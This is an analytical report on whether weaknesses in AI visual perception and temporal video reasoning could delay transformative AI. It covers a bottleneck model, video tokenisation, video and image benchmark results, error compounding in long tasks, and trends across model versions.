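# Would gaps in visual perception and temporal reasoning delay transformative AI?

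## What it means for a missing ability to delay transformative AI

The AI systems of late 2026 prove famous theorems and write most of the code at the laboratories that build them, but they still misread short videos and everyday scenes that most people understand at a glance. The question is whether such gaps would delay transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and how much a forecast of its arrival should change if several gaps must all close first.

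Perception means extracting what is present in an image, video or sound, before any reasoning about it. A model that reports a blue ball as red has failed at perception. Temporal visual reasoning means drawing conclusions that depend on the order, timing or motion of things in view. A model watching a shell game fails at this if it finds all three cups in every frame, and the ball whenever it is visible, but still loses track of which cup hides the ball.

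### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which adopted the term in 2016 for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers kept taking this to mean something smaller. To show the size intended, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. An AI that made offices somewhat more productive would fall far short of this. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) discusses lesser levels of transformation, such as surveillance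 that makes it permanently harder to oppose an authoritarian government. This report uses the term in its larger sense.

The forum LessWrong, in its entry on the subject, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world. In this account, AGI means AI that matches a capable human across the range of cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists definitions based on economically valuable work, on human professions, and on the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the last of these and divides those abilities into ten components, including visual processing.

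If AGI is defined to include seeing as well as an educated adult, then a system with poor sight is not AGI. Whether that system could still transform the economy, and so count as transformative AI, is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the transformation would happen.

### Three outcomes that need different abilities

Forecasts of transformative AI tend to run through one of three outcomes, and these make quite different demands on sight.

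Automated AI research means AI that does the work of producing better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if it handles the whole cycle of research and development without human input. The need for sight seems modest, since most of the material is code, papers, logs and tables of numbers. Automating this research could still have large consequences through what forecasters call a software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI without waiting for new hardware or work in the physical world.

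Automating most remote work means automating most jobs that a person can do through a computer. Much of this work is text too, but it also includes checking a slide for overlapping labels, operating a program that has only a graphical interface, editing footage and following a video call.

Automating physical work adds driving, building, nursing and repair. For these tasks, a system has to see a changing scene, predict how it will change next and act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their definition of AGI. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

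Whether gaps in visual perception delay transformative AI depends on which development is expected to cause the transformation. Someone who expects it to begin with automated research can accept every bad vision test score and still forecast an early date. But the same scores are a reason to expect a later date if change on the scale of the industrial revolution requires machines to do physical work, as others think.

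### When a gap is a bottleneck

A missing ability delays transformative AI only if transformative AI requires it, no adequate workaround exists, and the ability arrives after everything else that is required. An ability that meets all three conditions is a bottleneck, and transformative AI arrives only when that ability does.

The test fits in one line. For an ability that the outcome does need, let *A* be the date when AI acquires it, *W* the date when an adequate workaround exists, and *R* the date when everything else is ready. Then

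$$\text{delay} = \max\big(0,\ \min(A, W) - R\big).$$

Suppose everything else needed for transformative AI is ready in 2031, a workaround for poor vision arrives in 2032, and good vision arrives in 2034. The gap then delays transformative AI by one year. If good vision instead arrives in 2030, the gap causes no delay, however badly AI handled visual tasks in 2026. We can therefore infer little about timing from a list of things AI cannot yet do. The list shows that *A*, the date the ability arrives, is in the future, but *R*, the date everything else is ready, usually is too.

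The dates also affect one another. If automated AI research comes first and does not need good sight, it could bring *A* forward for the other two outcomes. A gap that seems likely to take ten years to close at the present pace of research might then close much sooner.

Most of the difficulty in applying the test is in deciding whether a workaround is "adequate". A workaround gets the result without the ability, as when a program reads a web page's underlying code instead of looking at the page. To be adequate, it must be accurate, cheap and fast enough for the job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the need for speed with the example of a car, which must identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly.

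Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of workarounds that use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Their main example is memory. Models that cannot retain new information between sessions instead reread very long inputs, which takes a lot of compute and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a fair warning about measuring general intelligence, but it matters less for forecasting AI's effects, where a workaround counts if it does the job. Still, a workaround may succeed on an hour-long task and fail on a month-long one, so each has to be shown to work at the scale the outcome requires.

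### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates it with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

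Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. About a billion years of selection shaped the sensory and motor parts of the human brain, so people perceive very well without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, it isn't intrinsically hard but feels hard because people are not yet good at it.

One reason for doubt is that reasoning may not be separable from the older abilities. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, accepts that reasoning is recent but suggests that it builds on what animal brains had already learned, so there may be no separate skill of abstract thought that a machine could easily learn. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired in the 1970s worked only in narrow, closed settings such as stacking blocks.

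The language models of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. They reason well in mathematics but see poorly, roughly as Moravec would have predicted. But they learned to reason from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a great deal of common sense that people acquired by seeing and handling things.

Narayanan's other objection, which bears more directly on forecasting, is that researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The tasks they do discuss will therefore seem to show a paradox whether or not one exists. The paradox also doesn't predict when machines will gain an ability. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of a problem that would stay hard, until performance jumped around 2012, so the billion years of evolution behind human perception were a poor guide to how long the engineering would take. Most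 of the scientific ideas behind the jump already existed when Moravec's book came out, but progress had to wait until researchers ran them on graphics processors.

### How a model takes in a video

Some failures on video occur simply because the model never received the relevant moment. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Software samples still frames from the video at a fixed rate, so the model receives these frames rather than a continuous stream. The software also divides each frame into small patches. An encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into tokens, the same kind of unit the model uses for pieces of words. The model reads the tokens from all the frames in sequence, along with the tokens of the question.

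According to Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, the software samples one frame of video per second by default. At the higher of two resolutions, each frame becomes 258 tokens, so an hour of video takes 258 × 3,600 = 928,800 tokens. Sound adds 32 tokens per second, for a total of about 1.04 million. That roughly fills a context window (the amount a model can read at once) of one million tokens, so the guide gives one hour as the limit at this resolution.

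Newer models use fewer tokens by default. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per video frame as the default and 280 at the high setting. The table gives the cost of an hour of video without sound at each rate, and the cost if the video ran at the 24 frames per second of ordinary film.

| Setting | Tokens per frame | One hour at 1 frame per second | One hour at 24 frames per second |
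|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini video guide, higher resolution | 258 | 928,800 | 22.3 million |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 70 | 252,000 | 6.0 million |
| Gemini 3 and 4, high | 280 | 1,008,000 | 24.2 million |

The last column explains why developers sample so sparsely. *Infinite Video Understanding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an even higher figure of over a million tokens for one minute of video at full frame rate, which implies about 700 tokens per frame. According to the paper, sparse sampling and heavy compression keep the token count manageable but discard fine detail. Detail is lost within frames as well as between them. By default, Gemini 3 and 4 use 1,120 tokens for a still photograph, sixteen times as many as for a frame of video.

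An event that lasts a third of a second, such as a hand flicking a coin into one of two boxes, can fall entirely between the frames a model receives. If it starts 12.4 seconds into the clip, it ends before 12.8, but the model gets frames only at 12 and 13 seconds. At this rate, a frame has a one in three chance of catching an event of this length that starts at a random moment. Even then, the frame shows the hand in one position, which may not reveal which way it was moving. Guaranteeing two frames of the event takes six frames per second, and at that rate an hour of video takes about 1.5 million tokens, even at the low setting of 70 tokens per frame.

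A model can process every frame of a short clip using a small fraction of its context window. Ten seconds at 24 frames per second and 70 tokens per frame comes to 16,800 tokens, and Google lets developers raise the sampling rate. If a model fails on a ten-second clip sampled at one frame per second, the low sampling rate may be the cause, but if it received every frame and still got the order of events wrong, the weakness is in the model.

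There is also a workaround for long videos. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a feature that Google launched in September 2026. The model searches the video itself and resamples chosen stretches at a higher frame rate. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens and raises accuracy by up to 7%. Like a person skipping through a video with a remote control, the model would probably miss an event that leaves no trace in the transcript or the coarse frames.

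### Reading the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems and track changes over time. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many published baselines come from smaller or more select groups, so the meaning of "below human level" depends on the baseline used.

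Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. The number of tries matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly scores 50% on pass@1, but with four independent tries it would answer about 94% of the questions correctly at least once.

The usual measure for longer work is the time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the AI can keep running. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, records how long the successful attempts take, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human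 time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best AI models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and their time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

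The tasks behind these figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a week-long horizon in software and a horizon of minutes or less on work that depends on watching something happen.

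## Short-video tests that a single frame cannot answer

A model can do well on a video test without following the video. Some questions can be answered from their wording alone, and many others need only one still frame. EgoSchema, a multiple-choice test on three-minute clips from cameras that people wear, has both problems. *Omnia de EgoTempo* (Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Google's Gemini models got 31.3% of EgoSchema questions right with no video, 50.6% with the middle frame of each clip, and 70.5% with one frame per second. In the original EgoSchema evaluation, models scored below 33% and people about 76%, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026). Gemini's 70.5% is close to the human score, but it is weak evidence that models understand video nearly as well as people do, because a single frame was enough for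 most of that score.

On EgoTaskQA, an older test, the model scored 57.8% from the text of the questions alone but only 40.6% when it also had the middle frame. When asked whether the fridge had changed because someone opened something, it tended to answer "no" if the frame didn't show the fridge.

Plizzari and colleagues built EgoTempo to avoid this. It has 500 questions on clips averaging 45 seconds, such as how many times a person opens the fridge or what she does right after draining a plate. The same model scored 10.0% from the text alone, about 9% from one frame and 39.1% from one frame per second. The single-frame score is low partly because the researchers removed questions that Gemini could answer from one frame, and partly because answers are open-ended, so guessing adds little to the score. I find the effect of extra frames more informative. Going from one frame every ten seconds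 to one every second barely changed the EgoSchema score (69.8% to 70.5%), but it doubled the EgoTempo score (19.0% to 39.1%).

### Tests that remove the shortcut

Later tests are designed so that no single frame holds the answer. In SpookyBench, which Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues introduced in *Time Blindness* (2025), every frame is a field of random black and white dots. The dots inside a hidden shape drift one way and the dots around it drift the other way, so a word or an object is visible while the clip plays and vanishes when it pauses. The 451 clips average seven seconds, and six people identified 98% of them. Every model scored zero, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers told them that the content was visible only through change over time. Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the clip contained. However, the paper's analysis of signal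 strength reports 85.7% accuracy on words above a certain threshold, which is hard to reconcile with every model scoring zero.

*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tests whether models can detect a change only in the order of ordinary pictures. Its benchmark, TimeCatch, has 6,889 sequences of four to eight frames, from animations of colliding objects, driving footage and competitive diving. The researchers swapped two neighbouring frames in some sequences, and the model had to tell whether a swap had happened. They tested five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The highest score on any of the four datasets was 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%, while people scored between 75.0% and 91.7%. The model that scored 57.4% detected a frame of pure noise at least 93% of the time, so it was evidently processing the whole sequence. The paper also cites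 TimeBlind, a 2026 benchmark of event order that found another large gap between people and models.

Other tests require a model to remember what has gone out of sight. *Video-MME-Logical* (Kwan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses program-generated clips in which cups swap places, letters light up one at a time or shapes fall through the frame. Its 3,750 test clips cover 25 tasks at three levels of difficulty. People scored 95.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.6% and GPT-5.4 22.7%. Gemini's 28.6% may be slightly high, since its scores at the three levels (33.1%, 24.1% and 20.6%) average 25.9%.

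The largest of these tests is GRIP-V, which Hanif, Khan and colleagues describe in *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026). It has a million questions about 40 kinds of simulated scene, arranged in five levels. For a train of gears, a question on the lowest level is how many gears there are, and one on the highest is which gears would reverse if the driving gear did. Hanif and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models on 100,000 of the questions. The best model scored 55.6%, compared with 28.1% for always giving the most common answer. On 7,720 of these questions that people also answered, the best model scored 61.1% and people scored 91.2%. The best model score on each level fell from 81.7% on the lowest to 45.0% on the highest, while people stayed above 84% on every level.

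*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) presents REVEAL, a test that includes clips with something visibly wrong in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of anomalies within a frame, such as an inserted object or a shift in colour, but only 30.6% of anomalies across frames, such as shuffled frames or several missing seconds. People noticed 93% of the first kind and 97% of the second. In a reversed clip of a candle visibly rebuilding itself, one model described the candle as melting.

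| Study and test | Items | Models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues, SpookyBench | 451 clips | Up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 98% |
| Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, swapped frames | 6,889 sequences | Five small open-weight models | 57.4% (guessing: 50%) | 75.0–91.7% |
| Kwan and colleagues, Video-MME-Logical | 3,750 clips | Up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.6% | 95.9% |
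| Hanif and colleagues, GRIP-V | 7,720 questions | Eleven open-weight models | 61.1% | 91.2% |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, anomalies in time | Part of a 268-video set | Up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.6% | 97% |

None of the five studies in the table tested a GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 model. Only one tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest proprietary models in the table's studies. The scores therefore come from the previous generation of leading models or older ones, and current models may do considerably better.

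The human scores also call for some caution, because most are based on only a handful of people, and Hradil and Sánchez Villegas let their participants flip back and forth between frames. But most of the gaps between people and models are so wide that a better sample of people would hardly change the results.

### Following one item through

The easy cup-tracking clips that Kwan and colleagues use last ten seconds and contain four swaps. One such clip might start with three cups, with the ball under the left one. The cups would then trade places as follows.

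| Swap | Cups that trade places | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left and middle | Middle |
| 2 | Middle and right | Right |
| 3 | Left and right | Left |
| 4 | Left and middle | Middle |

The model is asked where the ball ends up, and the correct answer is "middle". At the study's rate of two frames per second, it receives 20 frames, or about five per swap. It has to work out each swap from those frames and update the ball's position. If it misses the third swap, it still places the ball on the right when the fourth begins, and since the fourth doesn't involve the right-hand cup, it answers "right".

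Errors can also cancel out and produce a correct answer. A model that detected the first swap and then hallucinated three swaps of the outer cups would still answer "middle". Half of the tasks that involve tracking a hidden state therefore require the complete list of moves. In Kwan and colleagues' published example, GPT-5.4 gave the right final position but the wrong list of swaps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong number of swaps.

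Gemini scored 14.0% on the easy state-tracking tasks and 3.0% on the hard ones, where people scored 93.5%. A hard cup clip has eight swaps in 20 seconds, the same pace as the easy one, so the extra difficulty comes from having to keep track for longer. Part of the low score comes from strict marking, because one wrong step makes the whole list wrong. On the easy tasks that ask only for the final answer, Gemini's score works out at about 20%.

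### Why models fail

Models may fail because they get too few frames. People's accuracy on SpookyBench rose from zero at one frame per second to 59.4% at ten and 95.6% at 30. But GPT-4o and three Qwen models scored zero at every rate. Upadhyay and colleagues did not include Gemini in that comparison, and sampling alone could explain its zero because it takes one frame per second by default.

A shortage of frames explains much less on other tests. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas give the model every frame as a separate picture, so sampling skips nothing, and sequences of up to 16 frames didn't help. Hanif and colleagues found that three models did about as well with 16 frames as with the full clip. More frames help when the model would otherwise miss the crucial moment, as on EgoTempo, but they don't seem to help when it misreads evidence it already has.

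Models do make some use of motion. When Hanif and colleagues showed only the final frame, three of five models lost 14 to 15 points after adjusting for guessing. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the two strongest models in that comparison by about 10 points each.

#### What the encoder passes on

Another possible cause is the encoder that turns frames into tokens. Sethuraman and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that its encoder blends neighbouring frames in pairs and processes each pair separately, so the language model has to make any comparison between pairs.

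They also used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a fact can be read from a network's internal activity. A probe for how the camera was moving scored 39.3% at the encoder, compared with 25% for guessing, and did no better at any later stage. If the encoder hardly records a signal, later reasoning cannot recover it.

One experiment separates trouble combining information across time from unfamiliarity with strange clips. Sethuraman and colleagues cut a picture into quarters and showed them either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% of questions correctly when the quarters appeared in sequence and 76% when they appeared together. People scored 84% and 96%. The quarters were identical in both conditions, so most of Gemini's difficulty with the sequence came from having to join them across time.

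SpookyBench offers similar evidence. Upadhyay and colleagues ran a standard optical-flow algorithm, which estimates how each part of an image moves between frames, and drew the resulting outlines onto the frames. This raised GPT-4o's score from zero to 59.1%. The workaround was much less effective on moving scenes, where limbs that move in different directions break up the outline. GPT-4o scored only 3.5% on these scenes, compared with 83.3% on still objects.

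#### What training can fix

The encoder can't be the only problem, because some models improve a great deal with training on the right task. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas further trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on swapped frames from one set of animations. Its accuracy on unseen clips from that set rose from 49.6% to 96.5%. Kwan and colleagues froze the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B and trained only the language model, which raised the score on their test from 11.9% to as much as 39.2%. The encoder and the sampling rate did not change, so the original model had been failing to use information it already received.

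This fits the idea that ordinary training rarely requires models to track the order of events. If one frame is enough to answer half the questions about a video, a model can learn to answer those questions without learning to follow events. The fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence for this, since neither study examined the original training data.

This kind of training had limits. Kwan and colleagues got most of their gain from the first 25,000 examples, which raised the score to 36.8%, and going from 375,000 to 500,000 lowered it slightly. They trained only on easy clips. On hard questions about movement and direction, their best model rose from 12.5% to 69.5%, but on hard state-tracking questions, which require keeping track of hidden things for longer, it went from 4.8% to 4.2%.

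In SpookyBench, two models still scored zero after fine-tuning on up to 1,100 clips. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture is the cause. They may be right, but 1,100 clips is a small training set, so the result doesn't rule out that training on far more data would work.

#### Expectations that override the video

Sometimes a model has the evidence but still answers with what usually happens. Sethuraman and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards. At the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe was right 73.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was 67.9% at the ninth layer of the language model and 51.4% at the eighteenth. So the model registers the direction of time early on but loses it, at least in a form that a simple probe can read, before it answers. That would explain the melting candle. However, the probes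 cover only this model, and nobody outside Google can run them on Gemini.

The same study asked about the order of steps in cooking videos after shuffling the steps, blanking the screen or substituting an unrelated video. Giving the usual order of steps accounted for between 56% and 70% of the models' errors, compared with 2.6% of people's. When shown ten seconds of black screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to answer only 9.3% of the time.

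Larger models had the same weakness. Detection of anomalies within a frame rose from 19.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 56.2% in the 72-billion-parameter version, but detection of anomalies in time stayed just under 3%.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has helped a lot in mathematics. On these tests the results are mixed. When Kwan and colleagues compared ordinary and "thinking" versions of several models, scores fell with thinking from 11.9% to 6.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 11.8% to 10.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model in the same family, but rose from 2.9% to 7.6% for KimiVL. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas also found that thinking helped on some datasets and hurt on others. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on SpookyBench, models described in detail cats and buildings that weren't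 there.

Thinking raised the larger Qwen model's score on easy clips from 14.5% to 16.0% but lowered its score on hard clips from 8.7% to 6.1%. I suspect that writing out steps helps when the steps are right, but carries an early misreading into later steps when they aren't.

Training on correct chains of reasoning helps. In the study by Kwan and colleagues, the best model trained on worked reasoning reached 39.2%, compared with 30.6% for the best one trained on answers alone. Longer reasoning may therefore become useful once models read the individual events more reliably. Hanif and colleagues did not test whether it already helps newer open-weight models, because they switched thinking off where they could and limited replies to 16 tokens.

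The prompt also affects scores. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas normally give the model a short description of the scene. When they left it out, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the diving clips rose from 57.4% to 74.6%, close to the lowest human score on any of the datasets. The other three datasets showed much smaller changes, but the gap between the model and people on the diving clips is not purely a failure of visual perception, since removing the description narrowed it so much.

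### From artificial clips to useful work

Hanif and colleagues warn against reading their scores as an estimate of how well models understand real video. Their scenes are clean, mostly flat and free of camera noise. Real footage is messier, but it also has sound, context and familiar patterns. Shortcuts that spoil a test can be good evidence in practical work, where a model that assumes candles melt will almost always be right.

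The assumption fails when the job is to notice the exception. An editor has to spot a shot running backwards, and someone checking a procedure has to spot a step the worker left out. Hanif and colleagues tested something similar by putting one rule violation into some of their clips. Three models nearly always answered that nothing had gone wrong, and found none of the 25 illegal chess moves. Two others raised false alarms on more than 80% of the clean clips, so neither group would be much use for monitoring.

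Some evidence suggests that the weakness extends beyond artificial clips. On real driving footage, no model in the study by Hradil and Sánchez Villegas got above 53.9% at detecting swapped frames, about the same as on animations. But skill on one kind of clip transfers unevenly to others. Their fine-tuned model, trained only on animated collisions, gained 24.0 points on diving and just 2.7 on driving.

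None of these studies measured the same models at a job, so they can't establish how much useful work the failures would prevent. I expect the effect to be small for automated AI research and larger for work that depends on following unfamiliar events as they happen. Even in that work, AI may be able to do a narrow job before anyone finds a general solution. Kwan and colleagues trained on eight graphics processors for two days, which a company that needs to recognise one recurring kind of event could easily afford. Work that requires a model to keep track of many changes that nobody listed in advance is harder, and the extra training did almost nothing there.

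## Tests with everyday scenes and picture puzzles

The tests of temporal order left out the newest models. Two tests from the autumn of 2026 include those models and use photographs, generated pictures and ordinary clips instead of moving dots and swapped frames. These tests give a better idea of how fast models' visual perception is improving, and of whether their mistakes come from perception or reasoning.

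### What a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer what a scene implies, such as whether two more books of the same size would fit on a shelf, or whether the chains between the horses and a plough are bearing the plough's weight. The test has 522 questions, on 288 images and 234 silent video clips. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a human-written list of required points. An answer that misses any point counts as wrong, though most questions have only one point.

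Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so few of the questions can be answered from their wording alone.

The models tend to make the same mistakes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows six questions to which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. They answered that the books wouldn't fit and that the plough's chains hung slack. Shown a striped flag blowing towards the camera, they answered that the wind blew from right to left.

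Guo and colleagues sort the questions into four groups: time and cause, physical space, social life, and the patterns or rules that a scene implies. Astra did best on time and cause, at 58.2%, and worst on social questions, at 46.1%. Social questions were also the worst group for 21 of the 25 models. These results complicate the view that models are weakest at reasoning about time. People also did best on time and cause, at 97.0%, so Astra trails them by about as much there (38.8 points) as on the whole test (39.5 points).

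However, these questions test a different skill from following a ball under three cups. Three in five use a still image and ask, for example, what happened just before it or what will happen next. Once a model has interpreted the image correctly, general knowledge of how events unfold helps a lot with these. Clips were harder than images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average.

### Getting easy questions right every time

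*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler questions and has models answer each one six times, without tools. It has 544 prompts, 316 of them with a picture. In two of them, models must count the mugs that have no steam rising from them and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four that test the same skill. In the neon sign's family, one variant asks for the colours of the vowels in a phrase, and another for the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

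On a single try, the top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. The stricter score, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answered prompt *j* correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

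A model that answers three of the prompts correctly all six times, and the fourth five times out of six, has made one mistake in 24 answers. Its single-try accuracy is 95.8%, but its strict score for that family is 5/15, or 33%. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

These figures don't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people tried one prompt from each family, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and got 90.8% right. The top models scored higher than that on a single try. Nobody asked people to answer every variant four times, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%. If people made random mistakes on 9.2% of answers, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

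When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a prompt wrong, though, it nearly always gets it wrong again, so its errors don't look like random slips. It got 97.8% of prompts right on one try and only 97.9% when allowed four. Because its errors fall on a few prompts, its strict score is higher than the roughly 70% it would get if each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the other half from inconsistent answers.

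### Fifty steps at 98%

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps, gets each one right 98% of the time, and fails the whole job if any step goes wrong. Its chance of success is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

A job of 50 independent steps has a 61% chance of success if each step is 99% reliable, and a 95% chance if each is 99.9% reliable. An improvement of one or two points that looks trivial on a test can therefore determine whether a long job is worth handing to an AI.

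The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If the agent corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 2% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Software agents find and correct errors by running their code and reading the error messages. Without correction, a 500-step job at 98% per step would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the best models complete software tasks that take a person a week.

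Agents can also build their own checks. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that when GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with moving guards, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

Persistent visual errors are harder to repair this way. An agent that misreads which of two switches is on will probably make the same mistake when it looks at the same picture again. It needs other evidence, such as a status message or the effect of its next action. Visual accuracy of 98% may be enough for jobs that provide such evidence, but if the picture is the only source, the errors remain uncorrected and later steps build on them.

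### How fast the scores are rising

Both tests have results for successive versions of the same models. The table gives single-try scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense and the strict family scores on Humanity's First Exam.

| Test | Model line | Scores of successive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Sense | GPT Sol | 5.6: 30.0%; 6: 31.2%; 6.1: 46.6% |
| Sixth Sense | Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5%; 5: 30.5%; 5.5: 44.6% |
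| Sixth Sense | Gemini Flash | 3.6: 31.9%; 3.7: 39.8%; 3.8: 41.6% |
| First Exam | GPT Sol | 5.6: 54.2%; 6.1: 79.1%; 6.2: 86.9% |
| First Exam | Claude Opus | 5: 47.3%; 5.5: 63.0% |
| First Exam | Claude Fable | 5.1: 49.7%; 5.2: 73.7% |

The Claude Opus line's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense rose from 23.5% to 44.6% in less than half a year. Opus 4.8 was new in the summer of 2026, when Kelly and colleagues were writing their variants, and Guo and colleagues reported the score for Opus 5.5 in October.

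If the leading model kept gaining at that pace, it would reach the human score during 2027, but a few versions are too few to support such a forecast. Each score has a margin of error of three to four points, so GPT-6 Sol may be no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, whereas the next version scored 15 points higher. Scores also tend to rise more slowly near the top of a test, where the remaining questions are the hardest or have doubtful answers.

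Two older tests have scores for earlier models. On *BabyVision* (2026), a set of 388 basic visual tasks published in January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7, below six-year-olds, and adults scored 94.1. ClockBench asks models to read analogue clocks, and people score about 90% on it. The best score on an early leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* was 39.4%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.1% for the top model. Those scores predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, so they aren't evidence that AI in late 2026 can't tell the time.

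Andrew Dai, chief executive of the start-up Elorian, argued in an interview with Lorica (2026), *Reasoning Doesn’t Start With Language*, that scaling up systems designed around language may not solve visual reasoning. Elorian, which made Humanity's Sixth Sense with the data company Scale AI, builds specialised models for visual reasoning and would gain if Dai is right. The recent scores are evidence against a strong version of his argument, since general-purpose models made all the gains in the table. They don't refute it, because the laboratories haven't disclosed what changed between versions, and it may have been more than scale.

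### Questions chosen because models fail them

Building a test from questions that a model fails can exaggerate both the gap and the speed at which it closes. Suppose a model always gets 950 of 1,000 easy questions right and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its accuracy is 95%, but it scores zero on a test made only of those 50. If the next version learns to answer half of them, the test score rises from 0% to 50%, while accuracy on the original 1,000 rises only from 95% to 97.5%.

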